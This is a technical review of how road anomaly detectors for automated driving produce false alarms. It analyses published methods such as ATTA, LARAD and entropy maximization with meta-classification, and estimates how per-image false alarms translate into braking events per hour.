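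Researchers disagree on whether an alarm on an unusual object of a known class, such as an odd truck, is false. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, assume that semantic shifts are mostly local and that covariate shifts affect the whole image. An odd truck is hard to classify this way, because its strangeness is local but its class is known. Schmidt and colleagues count new variants of known categories as semantic cases, which a detector should find. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, instead treat a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unusual clothes as a covariate shift, and count a high anomaly score on either as an error.

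Unfamiliar scenes can also make a detector look better than it is. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector that separated clean roads from damaged ones almost perfectly. But the clean roads all came from Cityscapes, and the damaged ones came from another dataset, filmed in different places with different cameras. The detector also flagged lane markings, and the study concludes that it had mostly learned to tell the two datasets apart.

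### Rare classes and the likelihood ratio

Road and sky fill much of Cityscapes, while bicycles are scarce. A segmentation network is therefore often unsure about bicycles, and a detector that scores uncertainty may flag them. Hölle and colleagues instead compare two explanations for each pixel:

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

x is the pixel's features, a list of 1,024 numbers from DINOv2. The numerator is the probability of these features for an unknown object, and the denominator is their probability for the known classes. The ratio helps with rare classes because rarity alone doesn't make it high. If some bicycle features have a probability of 1 in 10,000 among known pixels and 1 in 1,000,000 among unknown ones, the ratio is only 0.01.

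Nobody can calculate these two probabilities directly, so Hölle and colleagues derive the ratio from their classifier, which distinguishes Cityscapes pixels from pasted COCO objects. If a pixel is equally likely beforehand to come from either group, then by Bayes' rule the ratio equals P / (1 − P), where P is the classifier's probability that the pixel is unknown. For example, if P = 0.8, the ratio is 4.

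An ordinary classifier can be very confident about pixels unlike anything in its training data. To prevent this, the classifier of Hölle and colleagues outputs two amounts of evidence, one for "known" and one for "unknown", instead of a single probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives α_in and α_out, and then:

- P = α_out / (α_in + α_out)
- the anomaly score, which is the likelihood ratio, = α_out / α_in
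- vacuity, a measure of missing evidence, = 2 / (α_in + α_out)

Some invented values show the effect:

| Pixel | Evidence for known | Evidence for unknown | Ratio | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car door | 98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rare kind of truck | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Object like those pasted in training | 0 | 49 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Object unlike anything in training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

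Dividing the truck's two amounts of evidence directly would give a ratio of 10. Adding 1 to each amount first lowers the ratio to 1.8, far below the score of an object like the pasted ones. But the last object, a real anomaly, scores even lower than the truck. The final score doesn't include vacuity, and where evidence is scarce, the method can't reliably tell a rare known object from a new one.

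Hölle and colleagues first tried the idea on single numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −0.4 and 0.4. An ordinary classifier became more confident towards −6 and 6, where it had practically no training data, while theirs became less confident. The ordinary classifier's confidence was justified in this case, although they call it overconfident, because one curve is about 122 times as high as the other at 6. Lower confidence far from the training data is more useful when the training examples are poor substitutes for real anomalies, as pasted objects are.

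Over five test sets, their method has an average FPR95 of 2.5%, compared with 4.4% for an ordinary classifier on the same features. More than half of this gain comes from a version of Lost and Found, where FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The obstacles in that dataset, such as boxes and pallets, look quite different from the pasted COCO objects. The result is therefore good evidence that caution helps with imperfect training objects, but much weaker evidence about rare classes. The results don't include false alarm rates by class, which would show whether bicycles and trains set off fewer alarms.

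The method also tends to miss parts of tyres and trailers, because Cityscapes vehicles have them too. This is a drawback of comparing pixels with known classes, since a tyre lying in the lane is dangerous even if it looks familiar.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

*LARAD* addresses this problem with training images in which the object is familiar and only its position is wrong. The developers placed background objects from Cityscapes on the road in other Cityscapes scenes, then removed images where the object floated or had the wrong perspective. The resulting dataset, Logic-6K, has more than 6,000 images. The objects match the scene in texture and lighting, so the detector has to learn that they don't belong on the road.

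The detector starts with a segmentation network that stays unchanged during this training. The detector marks an image patch as suspicious if its largest class probability is below 0.9. Each patch then exchanges information with its neighbours, and an added branch uses information from the suspicious patches to detect anomalies. FPR95 on RoadAnomaly rises from 4.0% to 6.1% without this exchange, and to 5.6% if every patch is marked as suspicious.

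Adding Logic-6K to the other training images, which contain pasted COCO objects and road anomalies, increased AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. The paper gives no FPR95 for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether Logic-6K reduced false alarms at high recall.

*LARAD* shows two false alarms, one on a carriage and one on distant mountains, and attributes both to textures and positions in the scene that did not appear in the training images. A detector that learns where things belong may therefore raise additional false alarms, because it can flag an ordinary object for its position as well as its texture.

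RoadAnomaly21 labels carriages as anomalies and mountains as void, so an alarm on a carriage would be a correct detection and an alarm on a mountain wouldn't count. LARAD's low FPR95 on that dataset is therefore poor evidence about either kind of alarm.

### Adding fog to the same images

Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, tested the effect of an unfamiliar scene by changing how images look while leaving every object in place. They used the 30 validation images of FS Static. In an altered copy of the set, each image had a 50% chance of getting fog, a 50% chance of a colour shift and a 50% chance of blur. Their method, anomaly-aware test-time adaptation (ATTA), adjusts a detector to each new image. These are the FPR95 values, in percent:

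| Detector | Original | Altered | Original, with ATTA | Altered, with ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 23.99 | 100.00 | 20.80 | 22.58 |
| Largest logit | 18.26 | 89.94 | 20.89 | 23.59 |
| Maximized entropy | 13.57 | 100.00 | 11.63 | 11.17 |
| PEBAL | 1.52 | 97.17 | 1.15 | 2.94 |

When Gao and colleagues made one change at a time, fog raised PEBAL's FPR95 the most, to 91.8%, compared with 6.3% with the colour shift and 2.1% with blur.

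The fog seems to have hidden anomalies as well as causing false alarms by raising the scores of ordinary pixels. About half of the altered images have no fog, and PEBAL should still work fairly well on them. If its threshold had stayed the same, FPR95 could hardly have risen much above 50%. For FPR95 to reach 97%, the threshold must have dropped below the scores of ordinary pixels in clear images too, probably because many anomalous pixels in fog had very low scores.

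### How ATTA adapts to a scene

ATTA first estimates whether the whole image looks unfamiliar. Many networks use batch normalization, which standardizes the values in a layer with the mean and standard deviation from training. Fog changes these values across the image, so the training statistics no longer fit. For each layer, ATTA measures how far the new image's mean and standard deviation are from those in training. It adds up the differences and converts the total into a probability, p, that the scene is unfamiliar. The layer then uses a mixture of the two means:

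new mean = p × image mean + (1 − p) × training mean

If the training mean is 10, the foggy image's mean is 4 and p is 0.9, the new mean is 4.6. The variance changes in the same way. A small object barely affects the image's averages, so it should keep its unusual values while most of the fog's effect disappears. A cow that fills much of the image might be harder to tell from a change of scene.

The estimate of p matters because adapting to every image increases false positives in familiar places. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which look much like Cityscapes, always using the new image's own statistics raised PEBAL's FPR95 from 4.8% to 29.4%. With ATTA, FPR95 was 4.5%.

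ATTA's second stage detects unfamiliar objects. It fits two bell curves to the image's anomaly scores, one for ordinary pixels and one, centered on higher scores, for anomalies, and uses them to estimate each pixel's probability of being anomalous. It treats pixels below 0.3 as known and those above 0.6 as anomalous, ignores the rest, and makes one small update to the network's last layers to make its predictions more confident. The network returns to its original state after each image.

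This stage could cause false alarms on an ordinary drive, where most images contain no anomaly. The method still fits two curves, and the higher one may then describe the most unusual ordinary pixels. The update would raise the anomaly scores of those pixels.

The gains on real photographs are smaller than in artificial fog. On RoadAnomaly, ATTA reduced PEBAL's FPR95 from 44.6% to 33.6%, and most of the improvement came from the first stage. Gao and colleagues list many ways these pictures differ from Cityscapes, including village and mountain roads, snow, night scenes, roadside viewpoints and deliberately blurred backgrounds. They chose ATTA's settings using the altered FS Static images, so the 2.9% in the table is probably somewhat optimistic. The drop on RoadObstacle21, from 12.7% to 2.8%, is more encouraging.

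ATTA is also slow. It increased the time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments, and a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten both times. ATTA's first stage also needs batch normalization, which many newer networks don't use. On one such network, the second stage alone lowered FPR95 on RoadAnomaly only from 19.8% to 18.6%.

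### Training on unfamiliar scenes

*Generalize or Detect?* addresses these false alarms during training rather than while driving. The method adds the outline of a foreign object to a Cityscapes label map, then uses an image generator to draw a new picture from the result. A written prompt sets the weather, the time of day and one of 100 cities. The new picture therefore contains a foreign object, and known classes such as cars, people and roads also look different.

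The detector then learns from differences between scores. Suppose a road pixel scores 0 in the original image and 4 in a generated snow scene, and a foreign crate scores 8. With the margins that the paper uses for one of its networks, the three penalties are:

- crate against original road: 10 − (8 − 0) = 2
- crate against snowy road: 5 − (8 − 4) = 1
- snowy road against original road: 5 + (4 − 0) = 9

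Negative penalties count as zero. Here the largest penalty comes from the snowy road's high score, so training mainly pushes that score down, while the other two penalties keep the crate's score high. The detector thus learns to treat snow on a road as harmless while still flagging a crate.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. ACDC-POC has 200 real street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with foreign objects added by an image generator. MUAD is computer-generated, and its known objects can look unusual too. FPR95, in percent, for detectors with the same type of network:

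| Detector | ACDC-POC | MUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.50 | 72.78 |
| Training with random image changes | 72.79 | 81.08 |
| PEBAL | 14.35 | 47.56 |
| RPL | 1.20 | 24.45 |
| *Generalize or Detect?* | 1.01 | 18.74 |

Random changes in colour, sharpness and contrast made FPR95 worse, although they are a standard way to prepare a network for new conditions. The network probably became more confident about foreign objects as well as familiar ones.

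The table doesn't show how much of each rate is due to the weather, because there are no results for the same images without the shift. It does suggest that the artificial fog in the *ATTA* experiment was unusually harmful. PEBAL's FPR95 is 14% on ACDC-POC, compared with 97% on the altered FS Static images, and RPL's is 0.6% on the real fog photographs. The generated objects may also be easy to detect, which would lower all the rates on ACDC-POC.

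Varied generated images alone weren't enough to reduce false alarms. When Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on them with its original training method, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly rose from 13.5% to 22.4%, even though AP improved. With their own training method, FPR95 fell to 7.5%. The generated images also increased false alarms in familiar scenes. With the original training method, they raised Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 on the FS Static validation images from 2.0% to 7.2%.

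### Whether these alarms are useful

An alarm on a carriage is arguably not an error. The horse may shy, the carriage is slow, and a careful driver would leave extra room whether or not "carriage" is on the list of classes. The same goes for an oddly loaded truck. An alarm also needn't trigger hard braking. *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that detections of unknown objects could be used to call remote assistance.

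This is a good argument for alarms on strange objects in or near the car's path, but not on distant mountains, which no car needs to slow down for. Bogdoll and colleagues look only at objects on the road because unusual things on the pavement or far away matter less for driving. Their system, which combines a camera with lidar, still flagged an ordinary tree because it mistook the strip between two roadways for part of the road.

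The argument also fails when the detector flags every unfamiliar street. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a strange object that the car should slow down for, and the detector flags 95% of these images. If it also flags 1% of the other images, about 9% of its alarms are useful, and an alarm makes such an object 87 times as likely as before. If it flags every image in a foreign city, only 0.1% of its alarms are useful, and an alarm doesn't make such an object any more likely. On the altered FS Static images, PEBAL did even worse at the pixel level. At 95% recall it flagged 97% of the ordinary pixels, so it was slightly more likely to flag an ordinary pixel than an anomalous one.

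A single warning that the whole scene is unfamiliar could still help by prompting the car to slow down or ask a person to take over. Schmidt and colleagues propose separate detectors for unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar objects, and the probability p in ATTA could serve as a simple scene warning. But in a city where every street triggers this warning, the car would have to drive very slowly or stop. Training on local streets is more practical there, and it worked well for UNO on Indian roads.

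## Counting false alarms as objects on Lost and Found

An alarm's usefulness depends on how many false alarms come with it, and the share of pixels wrongly flagged doesn't give that number. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) counted alarms as connected components on the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found. Its preferred setting, which includes a filter that judges each alarm, raised 290 false alarms, about one for every four images, and missed nearly a fifth of the objects. Without the filter, the same network at the same threshold raised 8,068 false alarms, although it wrongly flagged only 0.30% of the road.

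### Training for high entropy

The detector is the one that the 2021 benchmark lists as maximized entropy. It scores each pixel by the entropy of its class probabilities, divided by the largest possible value:

score = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 19

Here pⱼ is the probability of class j, and 19 is the number of Cityscapes classes. The score is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all 19 classes are equally likely. Two equally likely classes give 0.24 and eight give 0.71. A threshold of 0.1 flags a pixel that is 91% road and 9% sidewalk. A threshold of 0.3 does not flag an edge pixel split evenly between car and road, and 0.7 flags only pixels at least as uncertain as an even split among roughly eight classes.

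Ordinary training gives a network no reason to spread its probabilities on a foreign object. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained a network with two losses at once:

L = (1 − λ) × L_in + λ × L_out

L_in is the usual loss for Cityscapes pixels, −log p for the correct class. L_out applies to foreign objects from COCO and is the average of −log pⱼ over all 19 classes. If the network gives a foreign pixel 90% road and spreads the rest evenly, L_out is about 4.9. Its minimum is about 2.9, when all classes are equally likely, so training pushes the predictions for foreign objects towards maximum entropy. The weight λ was 0.9.

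The team excluded COCO pictures that contain Cityscapes classes such as people and cars, leaving 46,751. In each of four passes through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, they mixed in 297 of these pictures, chosen at random. FPR95 on Lost and Found fell from 35% to 9% and AP rose from 46% to 76%, while mIoU on Cityscapes dropped by only one point. The 76% was somewhat lucky, since eight longer runs with different random pictures averaged 72.6%. The source of the foreign objects affects AP much more. When the team used the void regions of Cityscapes instead of COCO, AP fell to 17%, because entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels.

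### Judging each alarm as a whole

Retraining makes the network more sensitive, which can add false alarms, so Chan and colleagues added a filter they call meta classification. It describes each alarm with 83 numbers, all calculated from the network's class probabilities. These numbers include the alarm's size and position, the ratio of its interior to its edge, the average and variance of several uncertainty measures, and the classes predicted just outside it.

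A logistic regression multiplies each of an alarm's 83 numbers by a learned weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability that the alarm is real. The filter then discards the alarms it classifies as false. It adds almost no computing time, and its weights can be inspected. After retraining, the alarm's average entropy was the most informative of the 83 numbers.

The combination works far better than a simple confidence score, as measured by AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a random real alarm above a random false one. For the original network's alarms at a threshold of 0.3, the regression had an AUROC of 0.97, while the maximum softmax probability had 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

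An alarm counts as real if at least one of its pixels lies on a labelled object. Chan and colleagues chose this lenient rule because they treat every pixel as a potential road hazard and want to overlook as few objects as possible. Alarms have no minimum size, so a single stray pixel on the road counts as a false alarm. Alarms outside the labelled road don't count, even if they fall on a roadside rubbish bin.

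### Misses and false alarms by threshold

These are the totals over all 1,203 images, where "filtered" means the retrained network with the filter:

| Threshold | Original: missed | Original: false alarms | Retrained: missed | Retrained: false alarms | Filtered: missed | Filtered: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | 33,584 | 99 | 21,967 | 302 | 245 |
| 0.2 | 136 | 19,456 | 127 | 17,000 | 303 | 271 |
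| 0.3 | 218 | 7,349 | 191 | 8,068 | 308 | 290 |
| 0.4 | 377 | 3,214 | 289 | 4,035 | 359 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 662 | 809 | 415 | 1,215 | 447 | 145 |
| 0.6 | 1,084 | 158 | 613 | 327 | 619 | 49 |
| 0.7 | 1,511 | 10 | 879 | 135 | 881 | 21 |

Chan and colleagues consider only thresholds of 0.3 and above acceptable. At 0.2, flagged pixels lower mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images by 3 points for the retrained network and 5 points for the original.

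Retraining alone helps most at high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.6, the retrained network misses 613 objects and raises 327 false alarms, compared with 662 and 809 for the original network at 0.5. The gain is much smaller at low thresholds, where few objects are missed. At 0.2, the retrained network misses 9 fewer objects and raises 13% fewer false alarms, a modest improvement for a method that cut FPR95 by about three quarters.

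To turn misses into recall, one needs the number of labelled objects, which the paper doesn't state. The published F1 scores allow an estimate, because F1 depends only on the misses, the false alarms and that total. A total of about 1,660 objects fits 26 of the 28 scores. In the 2021 benchmark, Chan and colleagues list 1,864 labelled components for the same number of test images, perhaps because they split or cleaned the labels differently. The following recall figures use 1,660, and the larger total would raise them by at most about two points:

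| Setting | Object recall | False alarms per image | Road wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, threshold 0.1 | 95% | 27.9 | 7.60% |
| Retrained, threshold 0.3 | 88% | 6.7 | 0.30% |
| Retrained and filtered, threshold 0.3 | 81% | 0.24 | 0.06% |

Some of the misses may be harmless because they are children that the network correctly labels as people, with low entropy. The effect is probably limited, since the images that the benchmark team later removed contain only 155 of the 1,864 components.

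### Small pixel rates and many alarms

At a false positive rate of 0.30%, the network still raised 6.7 false alarms per image, because each alarm covered few pixels. Lost and Found images have about 2.1 million pixels, of which some 15%, or 321,000, are labelled road, so the network wrongly flagged about 960 road pixels per image. That is an average of at most 144 pixels per false alarm, a patch of 12 by 12. The true average is lower, because some of the 960 pixels belong to correct detections that spill over the edge of an object. The original network at a threshold of 0.4 wrongly flagged only 0.08% of the road but still raised 2.7 false alarms per image.

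The two measures also change by very different factors. Going from the original network at 0.1 to the retrained one at 0.3 cuts the wrongly flagged road by a factor of 25 but the false alarms only by a factor of 4. Adding the filter cuts the wrongly flagged road by a factor of 5 and the false alarms by a factor of 28. The filter reduces the number of alarms more than the area because it removes mostly small alarms, which average no more than about 120 pixels.

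The counts also show roughly how many false alarms an FPR95 corresponds to. The retrained network has an FPR95 of 9%, but at a threshold of 0.1 it wrongly flags only 5.2% of the road, so the threshold for 95% pixel recall must be below 0.1. At 0.1 the network already raises 18 false alarms per image. The number at the lower threshold could be higher, or somewhat lower if neighbouring alarms merge.

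### What counts as a hit

The average labelled object covers about 1,700 pixels and counts as found if even one of them is flagged. With 28 false alarms per image, some objects will be flagged by chance. Suppose the original network's false alarms at a threshold of 0.1 were square patches of about 870 pixels, the largest average size that the flagged road allows, scattered evenly over the road. Roughly a third of average-sized objects would touch at least one patch. For the retrained network at 0.3, the same estimate gives about 6%. The 95% recall at the lowest threshold therefore comes partly from flagging so much road.

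Other researchers count detections more strictly. *MergeNet* (2018), which presents a detector for small obstacles, accepts a detection on Lost and Found only if more than half of its pixels lie on the obstacle. The 2021 benchmark also requires substantial overlap. Without the filter, maximized entropy has a component F1 of 55% on Lost and Found in the benchmark, compared with a best F1 of 69% under the one-pixel rule. The benchmark's figure covers fewer images, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference.

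A lenient rule does help with distant objects, on which a detector may be able to flag only a few pixels. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark that scores anomalies as separate objects, includes objects as small as 10 pixels because a car needs time to react to them. But it requires high precision on small objects, which the one-pixel rule does not.

### What the filter costs

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter removes 96% of the false alarms. It also discards 117 (8%) of the objects that the network had found, which raises the number of missed objects from 191 to 308. It removes 66 false alarms for each object lost.

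Raising the threshold would be a much worse way to remove these false alarms. Without the filter, the retrained network needs a threshold of 0.6 to get down to 327 false alarms, and it then misses 613 objects, twice as many as the filtered version misses at 0.3. No threshold on the pixel scores comes close to the filter's combination of misses and false alarms, which is the best argument for using the filter.

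With the filter in place, however, lowering the threshold no longer helps, and the network misses about 300 objects at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1 the retrained network alone misses only 99 objects, but the filter discards the alarms on another 203, for a total of 302. The extra objects found at low thresholds probably produce small, faint alarms that look just like false ones. A carmaker who wanted higher recall could set the filter to keep doubtful alarms, but the paper gives counts for only one filter setting.

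Chan and colleagues report that their method cuts total errors by 52%, from 1,242 to 598. The first figure is for the original network at 0.6 without the filter, which had fewer false alarms than the full method (158 against 290) but missed 1,084 objects. The paper gives this baseline an F1 of 0.69, although its counts give about 0.48. With the filter, the original network at 0.3 has 302 misses and 412 false alarms, for a total of 714 errors. Retraining reduces that total by only 16%, so most of the improvement comes from the filter.

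The filtered counts are probably optimistic for a new road. Chan and colleagues tested the regression on each alarm after fitting it to all the others from the same test images. According to the 2021 benchmark paper, these images are closely spaced video frames from only 13 scenes. When the regression classifies a dark patch of asphalt, it may therefore already have been fitted to the same patch from a few frames earlier.

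The experiment also doesn't compare the regression with a minimum size limit. On RoadObstacle21, the benchmark's size filter removed most of maximized entropy's false components without adding any misses. A size limit might have achieved much of the reduction on Lost and Found too, because most of the discarded alarms there were small.

### A neural network as the filter

Runtas and Petković (2024), in *Neural Network Meta Classifier*, replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network. It has 17,176 parameters instead of 76 and can learn combinations of features, for example that high entropy means something different in a large alarm than in a tiny one. AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.968, and AUPRC from 0.719 to 0.842. They saw the improvement most clearly in alarms of very few pixels.

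These results all use a threshold of 0.7, where a better filter can make little difference. Chan and colleagues count only 135 false alarms from the retrained network at that threshold, and it misses more than half of the objects. The logistic regression cuts the false alarms to 21 and loses two objects, so a perfect filter could improve on it only by removing those 21 and recovering those two. A perfect filter could do much more at 0.3, where 290 false alarms remain and the regression loses 117 objects, but Runtas and Petković give no results for that threshold and no counts of alarms or misses.

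A larger model can also memorise more. At 0.7 there are probably only around a thousand alarms to learn from, many from nearly identical frames, and Runtas and Petković used the same leave-one-out test. Part of the gain over the regression may therefore come from recognising scenes rather than judging alarms better.

Their other experiment varied the COCO pictures used for retraining. With the full set, they got an FPR95 of 15% on Lost and Found, compared with 9% in the original paper. They reached 9% by using only pictures in which foreign objects fill at most a fifth of the image. With pictures in which foreign objects fill at least four fifths of the image, AP was 48%, hardly better than without retraining. Clear outlines against a background seem to help the network learn what a foreign object looks like.

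### Later filters

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) repeats the counts for thresholds of 0.3 and above. The paper notes that the filter can't be compared with other detectors on AP or FPR95 because it produces no pixel scores.

Newer filters use evidence from outside the segmentation network. For example, Varghese and colleagues use a flatness check, Yan and Elger a CLIP comparison, and Liu and colleagues an object detector. This evidence should help most where the network's own output is misleading, as on a wet patch of road with high entropy throughout.

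Varghese and colleagues judge whole segments because removing false positives pixel by pixel could break connected components apart, which made the object-level results worse. An obstacle split into several pieces can produce several alarms, even though fewer pixels are flagged. They also link detections across video frames by how much their outlines overlap. A car could use these links to ignore alarms that appear in only one frame, but a manhole cover that looks odd in every frame would still cause a false alarm.

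## From false alarms per image to braking events per hour

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector with few false alarms per image can still raise thousands in an hour's drive. The number that would make the car brake depends mostly on how long each one lasts. At 0.24 false alarms per image, the rate Chan and colleagues reached on Lost and Found, a car that brakes only after ten alarms in a row could brake needlessly once in 55 hours or more than 300 times an hour. On real roads, the stereo-camera system in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) produced one false positive every 2 km, or 50 an hour at 100 km/h.

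### From pixels to alarms

A 2048 by 1024 pixel image, the size used in Lost and Found, has about 820,000 road pixels if road covers 39% of it, as in RoadObstacle21. An FPR95 of 0.1%, slightly above the best published rates on RoadObstacle21, means an average of about 820 false positive pixels per image. The average obstacle in that dataset covers 0.10% of the image, or about 2,100 pixels at this size.

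The 820 false pixels could be scattered specks or one solid patch, and only a solid patch in the lane could plausibly cause braking. The benchmark of Chan and colleagues ignores components smaller than 50 pixels, so the 820 pixels could count as anywhere from 0 to 16 false alarms.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Counted alarms are a better starting point. Turning the rate of 0.24 per image (more precisely, 0.241) into braking events takes four assumptions:

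1. The car processes ten images a second.
2. Ordinary roads produce as many false alarms per image as Lost and Found.
3. No image has more than one false alarm, so 24% of images have one.
4. An alarm in one image doesn't make an alarm in the next any more likely.

Under these assumptions there are about 8,700 false alarms an hour. If the car brakes only after k alarms in a row, the number of images per hour that complete such a sequence is 36,000 × 0.241ᵏ. That gives 29 for five alarms and 0.02 for ten. (A run of six alarms completes the five-alarm condition twice, so the 29 correspond to about 22 separate events.)

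The fourth assumption fails for anything that stays in view. Suppose the detector mistakes a tar patch for an obstacle from 50 metres away to 5 metres away. At 100 km/h the car covers those 45 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the patch appears in 16 images. It looks much the same in all of them, so the ten-alarm rule does not filter it out. A shadow or a painted marking would have the same effect.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that a false alarm continues into the next image. A share 1 − q of all alarms are then the first in a new run, and a run reaches k images with probability qᵏ⁻¹:

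events per hour = 8,700 × (1 − q) × qᵏ⁻¹

| Chance that an alarm continues (q) | Average run | Events per hour, five in a row | Events per hour, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (independent images) | 1.3 images | 22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 images | 270 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 images | 570 | 340 |

Requiring ten alarms instead of five removes practically all the remaining events if images are independent, but only 40% of them if q is 0.9. If just 1% of the 8,700 alarms came from patches that stay in view for 16 images, those patches would cause about five events an hour, about 300 times as many as independent errors would.

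If a car brakes at the first alarm, however, long runs make it brake less often than isolated errors would. The same 8,700 alarms then belong to fewer separate patches, about 870 an hour when q is 0.9.

### What the wait costs

The fifth alarm comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and the tenth comes 0.9 seconds after the first. At 130 km/h, a common motorway speed, the car travels 14 metres in 0.4 seconds and about 32 metres in 0.9 seconds.

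Those metres matter because small obstacles are hard to detect from far away. Ramos and colleagues found more than 90% of the obstacles on Lost and Found at distances up to 50 metres. Suppose a car at 100 km/h first flags a real obstacle at 50 metres, and its brakes act at once and slow it by 8 metres per second every second, which is realistic on dry asphalt:

| Response | Distance covered before full braking | Speed at the obstacle |
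|---|---|---|
| Full braking at the first alarm | 0 m | stops about 2 m short |
| Full braking at the fifth alarm | 11 m | 44 km/h |
| Full braking at the tenth alarm | 25 m | 69 km/h |
| Moderate braking from the first alarm, full braking at the tenth | 24 m | 52 km/h |

The last row shows a graded response, in which the car brakes at 3 m/s² while it waits for confirmation. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by at most about 10 km/h, which is much easier on the driver behind than an emergency stop. But the car brakes for every alarm, including those that never reach ten images. With q at 0.9, a new run starts about every four seconds, and braking each time would make the car practically undrivable. A graded response therefore still needs a detector that raises few false alarms.

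Waiting for detections in several consecutive images can also make a system miss real obstacles. If a detector finds an obstacle in 81% of images and the misses are independent, it finds it in ten images in a row only 12% of the time. Misses are probably correlated too, which would raise that figure, since an obstacle that is easy to detect in one image is usually easy to detect in the next. A practical system would still have to tolerate missed detections in some images.

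### Filters tested over time

Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, used a ten-frame rule of this kind on video. They wanted to search recorded drives for past encounters with an unusual object, but the first steps are the same as in a car. RbA scores each frame, a filter like that of Chan and colleagues checks each alarm, and a tracker links alarms whose outlines overlap and whose centres are close in successive frames. The tracker bridges short gaps, and the system drops any track shorter than ten frames.

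False alarms still limited the results. Shoeb and colleagues measured tracking accuracy with a standard score, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false positives and mix-ups between objects) to labelled objects. On Street Obstacle Sequences the score was 0.36, although RbA's FPR95 on the road there was only 0.33%. The tracker worked almost perfectly when given the true outlines of the obstacles, so most of the errors came from the detections.

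Without the filter that judges each alarm, the score fell to −1.57. Misses can't lower it by more than 1, so there must have been at least 1.57 false positives and mix-ups per labelled obstacle. If the ten-frame rule applied in this test, as the method's description implies, many of the false alarms lasted at least ten frames, which is fairly direct evidence against treating frames as independent.

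*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a similar result for a monitor that uses statistics of a lidar object detector's internal activity to predict when the detector has missed a road user ahead. With one scan at a time, catching 95% of these failures meant false alarms on 81.8% of the scans without a failure. Using four scans, taken half a second apart, lowered the rate to 75.9%. Four independent measurements of the same quality would have lowered it to roughly 60%, if the scores with and without a failure follow bell curves of equal width. The improvement may have been smaller partly because a failure can begin or end during the 1.5 seconds that the scans span. But the scans probably also share many of their errors, and images a tenth of a second apart should share even more.

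A filter over time did much better in *LSRE* (2025), which presents a monitor for dangerous traffic situations. In 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, the monitor wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A filter with hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to start than to keep going, reduced this to 0.98%. The paper attributes the original false alarms to fluctuations in the network's features, and such a filter can remove brief fluctuations. At ten frames a second, 0.98% would still be about 350 flagged frames an hour.

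### Location and a second sensor

A car can ignore alarms outside its path if it knows where the path is. *Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Road Obstacle Detection* (2023) uses a map made by spreading the obstacle locations from the training images over the road area. The method raises the scores of detections in likely places and discards those off the road. This could make obstacles in unusual places harder to detect.

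Shoeb and colleagues tested how much a more accurate road boundary would improve their results. Many of their false alarms were on the sidewalk, which often has unfamiliar objects on it and was sometimes misclassified as road. When they used the true road area instead, tracking accuracy on Street Obstacle Sequences rose from 0.36 to 0.68, and component F1 rose from 53.6% to 68.9%. On a set of computer-generated videos, component F1 rose only from 60.2% to 63.9%.

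Ramos and colleagues tested agreement between two methods. The first is a network that labels each pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. The second uses a pair of cameras to test whether small patches of the scene lie flat like road or stand upright like an obstacle. Both report obstacles as narrow vertical strips, and a false positive in the following results is one such strip, not a whole object:

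| System | Obstacles detected (%) | False strips per image | Images with a false strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 73.8 | 0.103 | 5.3 |
| Stereo alone | 55.4 | 0.573 | 28.0 |
| Both must agree | 42.1 | 0.009 | 0.3 |
| Either is enough | 84.1 | 0.669 | 30.4 |
| Combined by probability | 82.8 | 0.496 | 24.4 |

Requiring stereo and the network to agree removed 91% of the network's false positives but also 43% of its detections. If the two methods missed obstacles independently, they would both find about 41% of them, almost exactly what Ramos and colleagues measured. Stereo does best with obstacles that are tall enough in the image, while the network can detect very small ones by their appearance. Requiring agreement therefore discards many obstacles that only one method is good at detecting.

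Lidar has the same weakness when it is used to confirm detections. *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) notes that a scan can miss a small obstacle completely, and compensates by carrying over lidar evidence from earlier frames. A car that braked only for obstacles in the current scan would ignore a missed obstacle until a later scan hit it.

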